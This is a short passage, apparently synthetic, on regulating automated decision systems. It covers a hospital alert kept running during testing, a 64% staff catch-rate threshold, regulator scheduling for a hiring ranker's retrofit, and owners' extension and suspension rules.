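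The hospital alert keeps running, because switching it off might be worse. The routine checks are for patients whose alarm never sounds. If the test shows that staff catch fewer than about 64% of the alert's failures, the alert does more harm each year than the fraud flag, and the hospital should introduce the new thresholds sooner. While the hospital runs its test, the regulator can supervise the hiring ranker's retrofit first, since it needs only 15 inspector-days.

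An owner could apply for one extension of up to six months. It would have to apply before the deadline, show that it had kept to the interim limits, and submit some finished work, such as a tested set of thresholds. If it missed the new date, the owner would have to suspend the system or, in the hospital's case, restrict it to wards with enough nurses to work without it.
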